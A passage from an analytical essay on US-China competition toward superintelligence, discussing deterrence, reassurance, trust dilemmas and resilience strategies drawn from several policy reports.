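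Deterrence still requires reassurance. A threat to sabotage a project will work only if the rival believes that stopping the project will keep it safe. If Chinese leaders expected Americans to attack their data centres anyway, they would have no reason to slow down. Washington would then need to make a believable promise not to attack, but Hendrycks and Khoja say states can't trust promises of that kind. Still, China could believe this promise more easily than one about how the United States would use superintelligence, because China would still be able to retaliate if the promise were broken.

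Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could be sure the other would. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. They argue that a race would threaten everyone in it with war, loss of control over AI and, in a democracy, the loss of liberal government. If they are right, even a government that would happily dominate its rival might behave like a security seeker. But it would have to believe in the danger, and a government confident of controlling its AI would not.

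Another option is to keep either side from gaining a decisive lead, so that neither has to trust the other with one. Mazarr wants the United States to avoid falling far behind, while both countries make their societies harder to damage and formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning or slowing the race. Frelinger and Mueller would protect the American AI industry and develop defences against whatever weapons a rival's AI produced. A country that expected to survive its rival's breakthrough would have less reason to start a war to prevent it. But a balance can't last if the leader insists on staying well ahead, as American officials still do.

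CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026) uses "restraint" to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments and more attention to the economy. In it, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States, so Washington could rely less on punitive trade measures. If it did, its safety proposals would look less like attempts to hold China back. But they still want the United States to strive for global leadership in AI, and their strategy includes no promise about how the country would use a decisive lead.

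Resilience can also make reassurance harder. Mazarr's measures include hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry so that no attack could destroy it. Those steps would make preventive war less tempting, but inspectors would find it harder to count chips or rule out a secret project. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals might see heavy fortification as an escalation. A government that wanted to be both safe and believable could disperse and fortify its data centres while declaring their locations, but this would give its rival a list of targets.
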